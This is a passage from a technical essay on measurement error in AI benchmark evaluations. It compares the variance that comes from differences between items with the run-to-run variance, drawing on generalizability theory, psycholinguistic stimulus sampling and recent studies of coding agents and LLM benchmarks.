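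| 100 items × 5 runs | 2.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 500 items × 1 run | 1.7 points | 2.2 points | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With ten items, even unlimited runs would leave the generalizability coefficient at 0.67. Thirty items run once each also reach 0.67.

The analysis so far treats items as random. If the evaluator treats the ten items as fixed, the term σ²(mi)/N moves from error variance to universe-score variance, because a model's particular strengths on those items count as part of what the test measures. For the 10 × 50 design, the coefficient rises from 0.66 to 0.99 without any new data. Both figures are correct, but 0.99 applies only to a claim about those ten items. Brennan prefers to treat tasks as random in almost every case, and warns that investigators who use some traditional reliability figures treat tasks as fixed without noticing.

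### Tasks, examiners and occasions

Brennan's main example is a science assessment that the California Assessment Program ran in 1989–90. Students moved between five stations and spent about 15 minutes at each. Their tasks included finding out which materials conduct electricity and why the fish in a lake were dying. Three raters scored every answer from 0 to 4.

The three raters hardly differed. Overall differences between raters, together with raters favoring certain students or tasks, accounted for less than 1% of the total variance. Differences between students made up 29%, and the student-by-task component made up 48%, so the ranking of students changed a great deal from one task to the next. Brennan's D-study gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.73 for five tasks with three raters and 0.82 for ten tasks with one rater, so the second design is more reliable even though it takes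 a third fewer ratings.

The same data show how relying on one fixed task can mislead. The usual check on an exam is to correlate two raters' scores on one task, and Brennan's variance components imply a correlation of about 0.84. But the generalizability coefficient for one rating of one task is only 0.32. The raters agree about how well a student did on that task, which is weak evidence of how the student would do on another.

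In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) compared the California results with four other data sets, two of them from military jobs. Marine Corps riflemen carried out tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone, and Navy machinist's mates read gauges and operated equipment in a ship's engine room. Retired noncommissioned officers scored them.

| Data set | People | Tasks | Share of variance from person-by-task | Coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
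|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 3 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 5 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy | 26 | 11 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps | 150 | 35 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Raters contributed little or nothing in all five. Shavelson and colleagues found large person-by-task variance even among six nearly identical puzzles, in which students used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside a sealed box. This is evidence against the response from some reformers that the tasks were too dissimilar. Brennan adds that making an exam's tasks slight variations of each other would raise reliability by narrowing what the exam covers, which he generally considers a bad trade.

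Having two people mark the same answer corresponds to grading one transcript twice, not to running the task twice, although these results are often quoted as evidence for more tasks over more repetition. The human equivalent of a second run is having the student do the same task again on another occasion. Few studies have included this because it is expensive and awkward to arrange.

Shavelson and colleagues had one data set in which 26 students did two science tasks in May and again in October. Person-by-task differences that were stable across the two occasions accounted for 32% of the variance. Another 59% came from students doing better at one task in May and at the other in October. So most of what would have looked like a difference between tasks in a single sitting was change from one occasion to the next.

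Cronbach and other colleagues later raised this as a general problem, because most studies test each task on only one occasion and so can't separate variation between tasks from variation between occasions. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, by the same researchers who reported the 1993 findings, reanalyzed their data and agreed that both sources mattered. Sorting tasks into similar groups before sampling may therefore not help much, since it doesn't reduce variation between occasions.

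The correction makes repetition more useful than the 1993 paper implied, though adding new tasks still reduces error more. With the components from the two-occasion data, the error variance for one task on one occasion is 0.63 + 1.16 = 1.79. Repeating the task on a second occasion reduces it to 1.21, while adding a second task reduces it to 0.90. These components are rough estimates because they come from only two tasks and 26 students. But no values of the components could reverse the order, because each new task also provides a new sample of the variation between occasions, so adding tasks averages out both kinds of variation.

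The study also shows that ranking schools takes fewer tasks than measuring each school's level of performance. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that 100 students per school would need to do 5 tasks to rank schools with a reliability of about 0.80. They would need to do 12 to establish how well a school performs regardless of the others.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs. Two hundred participants each respond to the same ten nouns and ten verbs. The psychologist averages each participant's response times for nouns and for verbs, then tests whether the difference is large compared with its variation across participants.

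In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named the mistake in this procedure the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. As the blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) explains, the standard analysis treats participants as a random factor and stimuli as a fixed one. The result therefore generalizes to other people but only for the same twenty words, even though the study's conclusion is about nouns and verbs in general.

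Suppose, as an invented example, that nouns and verbs are equally fast on average, but individual words differ with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. The difference between ten random nouns and ten random verbs then has a standard error of √(900/10 + 900/10), or about 13 milliseconds. If the noun–verb difference varies between participants with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the standard error across 200 participants is only about 3 milliseconds. A gap of 13 milliseconds, which could easily arise from the choice of words, would be more than four of these standard errors. A test using that standard error would find a "significant" difference nearly 70% of the time, although nouns and verbs don't differ on average. Another psychologist who repeated the experiment with the same words would usually find the difference again, in the same direction.

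Clark's remedy was to run two tests and combine them. One compares the effect with its variation across participants and gives a statistic called F₁, which in a simple comparison like this is the squared number of standard errors. The other averages over participants, compares the effect with its variation across words and gives F₂. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂. In the example, F₁ is about 22 and F₂ about 1, so min F′ is just under 1, below the roughly 4 needed for significance.

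*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) used simulations to show that either test alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. It also found that min F′ is too cautious when the items barely differ, so researchers who use it may miss real effects. Researchers now usually fit *mixed models*, which estimate the variance from participants and from stimuli together. NIST also uses mixed models for AI benchmarks.

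Clark's warning changed practice in the study of language more than in other fields. Almost forty years later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny's *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) described the problem as pervasive and largely ignored, citing examples such as tests of implicit attitudes that use photographs of particular Black and white people. Wolsiefer, writing about the same kind of test, notes that results obtained in this way may fail to replicate with different but comparable stimuli.

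### Why more participants can't make up for few stimuli

The fallacy makes researchers see effects that aren't there. Even when they analyze the data correctly, an experiment with few stimuli may have little chance of detecting a real effect. The *power* of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. When participants are the only random factor, power approaches 1 as the number of participants grows. Westfall, Kenny and Judd's *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* (2014) showed that adding participants typically does not bring power to 1 when participants and stimuli are crossed.

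Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, plot a case simple enough to work out by hand. Participants respond to eight faces, four from each of two groups. The true difference between the groups is half a standard deviation, and differences among faces within a group account for 30% of the total variance. With unlimited participants, the psychologist would know the average response to each face exactly, and the only remaining uncertainty would come from which faces were chosen. With the total variance set to 1, the variance of the difference between the two group averages is 0.3/4 + 0.3/4 = 0.15, so its standard error is 0.39. The true effect is about 1.3 standard errors, but a test with eight faces requires 2.4 for significance, so power levels off at about 20% as participants are added.

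If faces accounted for only 10% of the variance, the ceiling would be about 47%. With 32 faces that accounted for 30% of the variance, it would be about 70%. Adding faces raises the ceiling, whereas adding participants only brings the experiment closer to it. In one field that Judd and colleagues mention, the average study had 80 participants and 12 targets, which suggests that researchers have thought of sample size mainly as the number of participants.

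Judd and colleagues also suggest a way to add stimuli without collecting more responses from each participant. If 30 participants give 15 responses each, they can all respond to the same 15 stimuli, or each can respond to a different 15, for 450 stimuli in total. The second design is always more powerful when stimuli vary. If 450 stimuli are too many to find, the researcher can split the participants into three groups and give each group a different 15, for 45 in total.

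Stimuli in these experiments correspond closely to items in an AI evaluation, and participants correspond to runs, because a researcher can add more of either without changing the items. A comparison between two kinds of task, with four tasks of each kind, therefore has the same ceiling on its statistical power however many times a model attempts them.

### The case for studying a few units closely

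Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend designs that take a very large number of measurements from very few participants. They reject the view that small samples are inherently unreliable, which had led some psychology journals to reject small-sample studies automatically. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself. Vision studies often use two or three observers, frequently members of the laboratory, and Smith and Little see no sign in that field of the replication failures that troubled social psychology. They acknowledge that many old small-sample studies have been forgotten for good reason.

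Some psychologists argue that theories in their field usually describe what happens within a person, and that averaging over people can hide it. If every learner jumps from knowing nothing to knowing everything, but at different moments, the average rises smoothly even though nobody learned gradually. With thousands of trials per person, a researcher can fit a curve to each person's data, and each additional participant replicates the whole experiment.

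These designs establish very precisely how a particular individual behaves under controlled conditions. A single clear case can prove that an effect exists or refute a theory that forbids it. But a few cases don't establish how common the effect is among other people. If only half of all people showed it, three randomly chosen observers would still all show it one time in eight. Vision scientists can generalize from three observers because individual differences on such precise measures tend to be small, as the vision researcher John Ross observed in a passage Smith and Little quote. In other words, the between-unit variance in their field is known to be low.

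The few units in these studies are people, and their counterpart in an AI evaluation is the model. The design therefore supports studying one model thoroughly, which nobody disputes. It gives much less support for using few items, since vision scientists vary their stimuli along physical scales such as contrast or duration. By measuring performance at several contrasts, they obtain a curve that also predicts performance at contrasts they never showed. Ten unrelated software tasks don't lie on a scale, so running each fifty times gives ten precise estimates but no curve for predicting performance on other tasks. An evaluator could follow the method more closely by varying one feature, such as the number of files an agent has to edit, and running each level many times. Repetition would then be a sensible way to use the available runs, and the conclusion would be about how that feature affects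 that model.

### If items are never a random sample

The formulas for random items assume random sampling, which almost no benchmark uses. A skeptic may conclude that σ_b²/N is meaningless and that only the standard error for the fixed set is valid.

Cornfield and Tukey (1956) addressed this objection in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, a paper otherwise devoted to the algebra behind G-studies. They held that inference from data to a conclusion usually has two parts, and only the first is statistical. Their example, in a passage quoted by Jessica (2024) in *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, is a genetic experiment on one race of fruit flies. The statistics cover only that race, but the geneticist extends the conclusion to the whole species, to all fruit flies or to a larger group of insects, and is often wise to do so.

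Cornfield and Tukey compared this to crossing a river by way of an island. A statistical span leads from the near bank to the island, and a span of subject knowledge leads from there to the far bank. The researcher chooses where to put the island. Placing it close to the near bank makes the statistical span short and strong, but leaves subject knowledge to cover almost the whole river. They thought it was often worth accepting a weaker statistical span to move the island further across, especially where subject knowledge is weak.

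If an evaluator treats the ten items as fixed, the standard error of 1.4 points from the earlier example of 10 items × 50 runs is valid, but it gives no statistical basis for conclusions about an eleventh item. Treating the items as a sample of "items like these" extends the inference to the population that the benchmark's creators were in effect drawing from. To extend it further, to real software engineering, the evaluator needs an argument about how the work resembles the items. Brennan asks for something similar when he says that investigators should be able to defend their tasks as a reasonable representation of the domain.

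The skeptic is right that a confidence interval for generalized accuracy leaves something out, but that is no reason to leave out the between-item variance too. Suppose the benchmark's selection of items biases its scores by 10 points relative to real work. Adding runs or more items of the same kind won't reduce this bias. Combined with the standard errors from the earlier example (12.3, 4.1 and 2.2 points), it gives a typical total error of about 15.9 points for 10 items × 50 runs, 10.8 for 100 × 5 and 10.2 for 500 × 1. Ten items are still clearly worse, but going from 100 items to 500 reduces the error by only 0.6 points, so the money would be better spent on items from a different source.

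### Choosing items instead of sampling them

A different response to the cost of items is to pick a few very informative ones. *Item response theory*, another branch of psychometrics, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a *discrimination* a, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. In a common version, the probability of success is

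p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The *information* that one attempt provides about θ is a²p(1 − p). With a = 1, an item that the test-taker passes half the time provides 0.25, while one that they pass 95% of the time provides about 0.05. An adaptive test therefore chooses each item to match its current estimate of the test-taker's ability, so that a strong test-taker doesn't spend time on easy items.

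Researchers began applying the idea to language models a few years ago. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo and colleagues selected 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU and used them to predict models' scores on the whole set to within about two percentage points on average. A random sample of 100 questions can have a standard error of up to five points. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann and colleagues selected questions adaptively, as adaptive school tests do.

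The extra precision comes from other models' answers. Many models have to answer the full set before researchers can estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination and choose the 100 questions. A small calibrated test therefore depends on a very large design with many items. It works as long as the items that were hard for earlier models are also hard for a new one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues found evidence of local dependence on a public leaderboard, which is a reason for caution because item response models normally assume that ability explains everything a model's answers have in common.

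The same assumption would make heavy repetition look far more informative than it is. If the formula held exactly, an evaluator could run one calibrated item until its success probability was known, solve for θ and predict every other score. But suppose a model of average ability (θ = 0) has seen a similar problem in training, and passes an item with a = 1 and b = 0 in 95% of runs instead of half. Solving for θ would give 2.9, far above the model's true ability, and more runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Spreading the attempts over many items lets such peculiarities average out.

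Predicting a model's score on a full benchmark is also different from estimating its accuracy beyond that benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* aims to predict accuracy on MMLU itself. A subset can at best reproduce the full set's result, including any error the full set has as a sample of a wider range of tasks. With σ_b² = 0.15, a 50-item benchmark has a standard error of 5.5 points for new items, even after unlimited runs. If five well-chosen items predicted its score perfectly, the prediction would still have a standard error of 5.5 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy. Selecting items reduces the work of tracking many models on an existing benchmark, but it doesn't show how they perform on kinds of task the benchmark leaves out.

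### Generalizability studies of language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply generalizability theory to language models, often with the models as examiners. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial for linguists who use models to rate learners' writing. In its example, three models rate 120 pieces of writing under four differently worded prompts, five times with each prompt. Repeated runs with one model and one prompt agree closely, at about 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74 when models and prompts are treated as random. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four calls that combine two prompts with two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore simulated the data, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about real models.

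*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) analyzed real answers to questions that ask models to recommend brands. It measured differences between questions, scoring each answer by the number of brands it named. With five runs per question, the coefficient was 0.96 for 250 different questions and 0.27 for five versions of a single question about gifts. The gap was due partly to run-to-run noise and partly to how much the questions differed. The 250 questions differed a lot, so a little noise hardly obscured the differences, while the five versions were nearly the same. To reach 0.80, Żatuchin's rule sets the number of runs at four times the ratio of run variance to question variance. That gives one run for the 250 questions and about 54 for the five versions, but the second estimate is unreliable because the 95% interval for the five versions' coefficient is 0 to 0.52. Żatuchin works for a company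 that sells such audits, and had to withdraw the paper's original recommendations on run counts because they were based on synthetic data.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on real tasks. Hardy and Kim asked 16 models to rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's students went on to learn. They then split the disagreement by lesson, rating question, model and prompt. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it. The models agreed with one another more than with human experts, and made many of the same errors. Combining several models into a panel worsened the match with student learning. Here, more runs or more models would not have averaged the error away, because most of it was common to all the models.

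## How large are the two sources of variance in current AI evaluations?

The invented example with σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.10 has an intraclass correlation of 0.6. In real evaluations, the correlation ranges from about 0.35 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the model. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 ran the same tasks enough times to give some evidence of how the variance divides between differences among tasks and differences among runs of the same task.

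### Short programming problems

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct measurement. In March 2026 they gave the 100 most recent free LeetCode problems to 16 models from five providers. Each model wrote five Python solutions to every problem under each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected each solution. They dropped one problem because five requests to one model returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs.

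With the detailed prompt, the median intraclass correlation was 0.74 and the median variance ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's confidence interval for new problems by 14%. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval could shrink by 23%. These figures cover 14 models and exclude two that ran under inconsistent or uncontrollable settings. The minimal prompt gave a similar median ceiling of 1.29, and no model's ceiling changed by more than 0.16 between prompts.

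The ceilings are low because all five runs had the same result on about 80% of the problems. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 59.6%, with a 95% confidence interval 18 points wide for new problems and 4 points wide for these 99. Treating its 495 runs as independent gives a width of 9 points, which is too narrow for new problems and too wide for these 99.

The study also ranked the 16 models by score and compared each with the next one down. If the ranking is meant to hold for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs were too close to separate at the 95% level, including all of the top three. The other three pairs were about 7 or 8 points apart. If the ranking is meant to hold only for these 99 problems, the run-to-run errors in the paper are small enough to separate about nine pairs. Much of the doubt about the ranking therefore comes from the choice of problems, and more runs would not remove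 it.

Zhou and colleagues stress that they measured one benchmark at one temperature. They used 0.3, while studies that sample many answers per problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. They also expect a higher ceiling on any benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. Estimates of the ceiling for individual models are imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 1.4 to 2.3.

### Agents that repair software

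Bjarnason and colleagues studied longer tasks, using SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench in which automated tests check each result. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperatures. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5.

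The paper doesn't give μ_w, but the standard deviation implies it. All ten scores come from the same 500 tasks, with one run per task, so their variance is μ_w/500. Setting this equal to 0.015² gives

μ_w = 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11

A standard deviation estimated from ten scores is imprecise, so averaging over all 12 configurations is safer, and it gives a μ_w of about 0.094. The total variance, p(1 − p), averages 0.192 at the scores these agents achieved. Subtracting μ_w leaves a σ_b² of about 0.098. The intraclass correlation is then about 0.5 and the variance ceiling about 2, so run-to-run noise contributes about as much variance as differences between tasks.

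This calculation assumes that tasks in the same run vary independently. If a slow server made an agent fail many tasks in one run, the standard deviation would include that shared effect and μ_w would be too high. However, the task-by-task results also show more disagreement between runs than on LeetCode. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-Preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its runs disagreed on 37% of tasks. Runs of Devstral 2, a larger model that solved 63.5% of tasks on a typical run, disagreed on 27%. The average disagreement on LeetCode was 20%.

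Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. They assume the median standard deviation, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The calculation includes only run-to-run noise, so it applies to improvements on these 500 tasks. With the average components above, ten runs instead of one would cut the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.4 for the fixed set, but only from 2.0 to 1.5 for new tasks of the same kind.

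### Agents whose runs disagree more often

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on their use of PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator. Each of the 200 multiple-choice questions asks for a quantity that the simulator can compute. The agent must write an input file, run the simulator, find the number in its output and choose an answer. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so it adds no randomness.

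The researchers ran GPT-5.1 on the full set four times, using an interface that shows a table of contents for the simulator's output.

| Correct runs out of four | Questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 42 |

The agent answered 118 questions (59%) correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. These counts give a μ_w of about 0.16 and a σ_b² of about 0.09, so the intraclass correlation is 0.35 and the variance ceiling is 2.8. The questions still differ in difficulty. If the agent had a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, four runs would give mixed results on 87.5% of them rather than 59%.

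The 59% figure describes one model with one interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and its scores in three reruns had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, compared with 4.1 for GPT-5.1. Three reruns are a poor basis for estimating μ_w, and the question-by-question counts are much more informative. GPT-5.1's standard deviation of 4.1 points on 200 questions would imply a μ_w of 0.34, which is impossible because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25.

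Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that runs often differed even in whether the agent finished. The agents had to find a published scientific model, such as one that predicts how RNA folds, and write the code to use it. The researchers varied five things, including how much information the agent received, its time limit and the size of its language model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks.

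On average across the tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. The share was 18% on astronomy questions and 72% on RNA folding. Agents had only 5, 10 or 20 minutes and failed to finish if they ran out of time, so some of this variation probably comes from configurations that needed about as much time as they were allowed.

Wiedmann and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.46 for scores on three of the tasks, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt. This correlation reflects differences among configurations, whereas σ_b² measures differences among items, so it isn't comparable with the figures from the other studies. Four tasks are also too few to estimate σ_b². The correlation shows that a single run doesn't reliably show which configuration works better. Averaging five runs raises the reliability of the comparison from 0.46 to 0.81.

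### A small "repeat effect" that is easy to misread

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that repeated runs hardly matter. It ran reasoning systems 30 times on six benchmarks, ranging from number puzzles to sonnets. One set of experiments kept the model fixed and compared ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through a tree of partial solutions. The other compared 12 models that answered directly.

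The paper then splits the variance of the item-level scores by source. "Repeat" effects account for 1.2% of it in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, so the paper concludes that rerun noise does not drive the variance.

However, the repeat effect is a *main effect*, so it captures only differences between whole runs, such as a system's seventh run on a benchmark scoring higher overall than its twelfth. If the system passes item A and fails item B in one run, then does the reverse in the next, the two runs have the same average and the repeat effect is zero. Independent noise mostly cancels out in this way. The benchmarks have between 50 and 109 items each, so only about 1% of such noise would appear as a difference between whole runs.

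The rest would end up in the residual, which was 24.8% of the variance for strategies and 26.7% for models. Because the analysis has already accounted for how difficult each item is for each system, the residual should be mostly within-item variance, which is the change in a system's result on the same item from one run to the next. Potamitis and colleagues describe the residual as unexplained and leave within-item variance to future work, so their paper doesn't show how much of the residual is run noise.

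If nearly all of it is, run noise makes up about a quarter of the total variance. The share would usually be larger for one system on one benchmark, because the total in this study also includes differences between benchmarks and between systems. ReasonBENCH is therefore consistent with the larger values of μ_w in the agent studies.

### The estimates side by side

The components for SWE-bench Verified and PHREEQC in this table follow from the published scores and counts. For LeetCode, each entry in the first row is a separate median, so the last two columns don't follow exactly from the components.

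| Study and system | N | R | μ_w | σ_b² | Intraclass correlation | Variance ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, median of 14 models | 99 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen-Turbo | 99 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, average of 12 configurations | 500 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | about 0.5 | about 2 |
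| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 200 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues, 432 configurations | 4 | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Potatmitis and colleagues, 22 systems | 50–109 per benchmark | 30 | – | – | – | – |

These differences affect how many times an evaluator should repeat each task. Running ten tasks 50 times each estimates performance on new tasks as precisely as running about 13 tasks once each, using the median LeetCode value. The equivalent is about 19 tasks with the SWE-bench value and 27 with the PHREEQC value.

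Repetition is more attractive when new items are expensive. With the LeetCode variance components, a second run per item is worthwhile only if an item costs more than about seven runs. The threshold falls to about two runs on SWE-bench Verified and about one on PHREEQC. For GPT-5.1 on PHREEQC, unlimited repetition would give more precision than doubling the number of questions, because it would cut the variance by more than half.

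### Why the ratio differs between benchmarks

The intraclass correlation depends mainly on how many items are of middling difficulty for the model. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of passing each of a share m of the items, and the rest are split evenly between items it always passes and items it always fails. Then μ_w = 0.25m and σ_b² = 0.25(1 − m), so the intraclass correlation is 1 − m.

Real items aren't this tidy, but the rule fits surprisingly well. The median LeetCode correlation of 0.74 corresponds to 26% coin-flip items, so the rule predicts mixed results over five runs on 24% of the whole set. The actual figure was 20%. For GPT-5.1 on PHREEQC, the rule gives 65% coin-flip items and predicts mixed results on 56% of the set, compared with the actual 59%. The same questions can be coin flips for one model and easy for another, so the ratio depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

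In practice, agents' μ_w does not approach zero as the temperature does, although Zhou and colleagues note that it should. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The average μ_w was about 0.08 at the normal temperatures and 0.11 at zero, a difference that could be due to chance.

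Potatmitis and colleagues compared three strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found a similar spread at each temperature. They suggest that the remaining variation may come from the providers' servers or random choices built into the strategies. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a low temperature makes repeated runs unnecessary, and should run any pilot at the same temperature as the real evaluation.

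Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge, but they don't always raise μ_w. Suppose every step of a task succeeds with probability 0.99 and a single error is fatal. A 10-step task then succeeds 90% of the time, a 70-step task about half the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. The within-item variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and then falls below 0.01. For agents that can notice and repair their errors, the variance would start to fall at a longer task length.

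The PHREEQC results show a similar pattern. GPT-5.1's runs disagreed on 47% of questions when the simulator's output was under 10,000 characters, and on 74% when it was between 20,000 and 50,000. Disagreement was also common with the longest outputs, but the agent failed about a third of those questions all four times. Output length is only a stand-in for task length, and some of these groups contain few questions.

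Tools, graders and the environment also add noise. LeetCode's judge rejected 7.3% of runs for exceeding a time limit, and Zhou and colleagues warn that identical code can pass on one submission and fail on another. Some strategies use an evaluator to score partial solutions during the search for an answer. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced that evaluator with one that was always right, on a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, average scores rose and the runs became more consistent. Someone running an evaluation may therefore be able to reduce μ_w by fixing a grader or an unreliable tool, which can be cheaper than more runs.

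The ratio also changes as a benchmark becomes *saturated*, meaning that models pass almost all of it. On LeetCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87%. Their within-item variances were nearly the same, at 0.042 and 0.039, but the between-item variance was 0.209 for Claude and only 0.077 for Gemini, because pass rates can't differ much between items when a model passes most of them. The variance ceiling was therefore 1.20 for Claude and 1.51 for Gemini. Repetition removes a larger share of Gemini's error, although that error is smaller to begin with.

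When a model's score is nearly perfect, repeating each item helps if the remaining failures are spread over all the items, but not if the model always fails the same few, perhaps because those items are faulty. Newer models outperform most of those in these studies, so a published ratio could be too high or too low for a stronger model.

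## Does repetition help more when two models take the same items?

The variance ceilings reported so far apply to one model's score. Many evaluations compare two models, often two versions of the same model, and both usually attempt the same items. Item difficulty that the models share then adds no error to the difference between their scores, so run-to-run noise can account for most of the error that remains.

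### The variance of a difference

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same N items R times. Write their success probabilities on item i as

p_Ai = a + t_i + u_i

p_Bi = b + t_i + v_i

Here a and b are the models' generalized accuracies. The term t_i is how much easier or harder item i is than average for both models, while u_i and v_i are peculiar to one model. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

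p_Ai − p_Bi = (a − b) + u_i − v_i

The shared difficulty t_i has cancelled. Miller calls the variance of this difference across items ω². It equals the two between-item variances minus twice the covariance of the success probabilities:

ω² = σ_b²(A) + σ_b²(B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B)

Run-to-run noise doesn't cancel, because a lucky run by A on some item has no effect on B's run. The two within-item variances add up:

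Var(gap) = (ω² + [μ_w(A) + μ_w(B)]/R)/N

In generalizability theory, this is the relative error for a pair of models. An evaluator who instead combines the two models' separate standard errors leaves out the covariance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this method counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

The next table uses the earlier invented example with 100 items, and both models have σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.10. The run-to-run part is 0.20 in every row.

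| Correlation of success probabilities | ω² | Standard error of the gap, one run | Standard error, unlimited runs | Variance ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 7.1 points | 5.5 points | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 5.9 points | 3.9 points | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 5.1 points | 2.4 points | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 4.6 points | 1.2 points | 14.3 |

Run noise accounts for more than half the variance of the difference between the two models' scores whenever the correlation between their success rates across items is above one third. At a correlation of 0.95, unlimited repetition would shrink the standard error of the difference by almost three quarters, compared with 23% for either model's own score.

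If new items cost nothing, they are still at least as good as repeats. With 500 attempts per model and a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the gap between the two models is 4.4 points for 10 items × 50 runs, 2.3 for 100 × 5 and 2.1 for 500 × 1. For a single model's score, the same designs gave 12.3, 4.1 and 2.2 points, so heavy repetition loses much less precision when comparing two models. If items are expensive, ω² replaces σ_b² in the formula for R* (when the two models have the same μ_w). For an item that costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per model rises from about 8 for a single score to 13 for a comparison at a correlation of 0.8 and 26 at 0.95.

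Miller works through a case with 198 questions, evenly spread success probabilities and a correlation of 0.5. Answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, Miller uses 1/9 for ω² where the stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller calculated.

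### How alike real models are

How much repetition helps a comparison depends on whether the same items are hard for both models. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* investigates this by *all-pairs comparison*. For every pair of models on each benchmark, Wang estimates the variance of the gap between their scores, split into paired prediction noise (the μ_w terms) and paired data noise (ω²). The data are millions of results on individual questions, some from public leaderboards. Wang's plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, because it is already clear which model is better.

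Some of the best data come from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. Models with similar overall accuracy also had similar success rates on individual questions. Run noise does little to obscure this pattern, because each estimate of p_i has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with one answer per task, showed the same pattern less clearly.

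At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. The total stayed the same, as in Miller's true/false example.

Wang also found that the total noise in a one-run comparison is predictable from the models' accuracy. A simple statistical model explains this. It assumes that success probabilities across questions follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average accuracy, and that two similar models have the same probability on each question. This distribution puts many of the probabilities near 0 or 1. Integrating over it gives a within-item variance of p(1 − p)/2 for each model, so the gap between the two models has a total variance of p(1 − p), the same as one model's score. This leads to Wang's rule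 of thumb that the standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of either score. The unpaired method would make it √2 times as large.

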